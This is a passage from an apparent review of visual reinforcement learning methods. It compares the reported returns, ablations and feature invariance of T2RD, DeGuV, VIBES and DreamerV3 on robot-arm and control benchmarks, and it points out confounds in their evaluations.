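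Wang and colleagues then gave SVEA the same mixture. Its scores rose to 592 and 650, closing about 60% of the gap on each task. The remaining differences of 133 and 183 points are better estimates of what T2RD's design adds. T2RD also benefits from variety, as it scored only 519 on the cart-pole task and 464 on the finger task with blending alone.

Even these differences reflect the whole design, not just the invariance penalty. To isolate the penalty, Wang and colleagues removed the consistency loss on two robot-arm tasks and kept everything else the same. On inserting a peg into a box, the average return over four changed environments was 120 without the loss and 157 with it. On reaching for a target, it was 21 without and 24 with. This is the fairest test of a feature penalty among these recent methods, and it suggests a modest benefit. But the results vary greatly between runs. In one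 of the peg tests, the returns were 68.5 ± 115 without the loss and 129 ± 91 with it. The reconstruction and prediction losses also compare altered images with original ones, so the version without the consistency loss was still trained to some extent to ignore the alterations.

*DeGuV* reports a large gain but does less to explain it. Its agent's camera measures depth as well as colour. A small network turns the depth image into a mask with values from 0 to 1 and multiplies the colour image by it, which blacks out irrelevant regions. Changes in colour and lighting don't affect the simulated depth image, so the mask stays stable. A contrastive loss pulls together the features of the masked image and an altered copy, and the agent learns its Q-values as SVEA does.

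On four robot-arm tasks from RL-ViGen, with three runs each, the average return was 311 for this method, 200 for MaDi and 196 for SVEA. These averages include the training environment. On a task with two arms, this method's return hardly changed between training (381) and the hardest test (372), while SVEA's fell from 423 to 123. On a block-lifting task, this method's return fell from 444 in training to 227 in the hardest test, where the standard deviation was 135.

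*DeGuV* also reports the share of its training return that each method kept, which can mislead on its own. On the easy tests, the contrastive method CURL kept 89% and the depth-guided method kept 87%, but CURL's average return over all settings was only about half that of the depth-guided method. The paper has no ablation that removes the mask or the contrastive loss, and the comparison methods did not use depth, so the gain could come from the extra sensor, more invariant features or both. On a real arm, the masks looked much like those in simulation, but the paper gives no success rate.

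### High returns without invariant features

Another experiment by Freed and colleagues is evidence against the idea that robust control needs invariant features. A robot arm had to lift a cube or turn a tap in front of photographs of real rooms, drawn from a pool of 88 scenes. The table compares VIBES with a version of DreamerV3 with about three times as many learned parameters. Returns are averages over six runs with 95% confidence intervals. The last column gives the share of nearest neighbours in feature space that showed the same room.

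| Task | Agent | Return | Neighbours with the same room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift cube | VIBES | 562 ± 69 | 8.0% |
| Lift cube | DreamerV3 | 607 ± 10 | 40.9% |
| Turn tap | VIBES | 757 ± 76 | 5.6% |
| Turn tap | DreamerV3 | 851 ± 70 | 41.0% |

Features that ignored the room would score about 1.1% in the last column. DreamerV3's features depended heavily on the room, but its returns were at least as high on average. The differences in return are not statistically significant, but with only six runs, that doesn't prove the agents are equally good. DreamerV3 also collected about twice as much experience. Still, an agent can do well across varied scenes while keeping a lot of information about them, if its network is large enough. A much smaller DreamerV3 scored only 435 and 105.

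The tests used the same 88 rooms as the training, so an agent that had learned the task partly room by room would not have scored worse for it. On the Distracting Control Suite, where the test videos were new, DreamerV3 scored 277 and VIBES scored 701. That contrast fits the idea that invariance matters most in unfamiliar surroundings, but the suite also has different tasks, moving backgrounds and a moving camera. Running both robot-arm agents in rooms not used in training would test this more directly.
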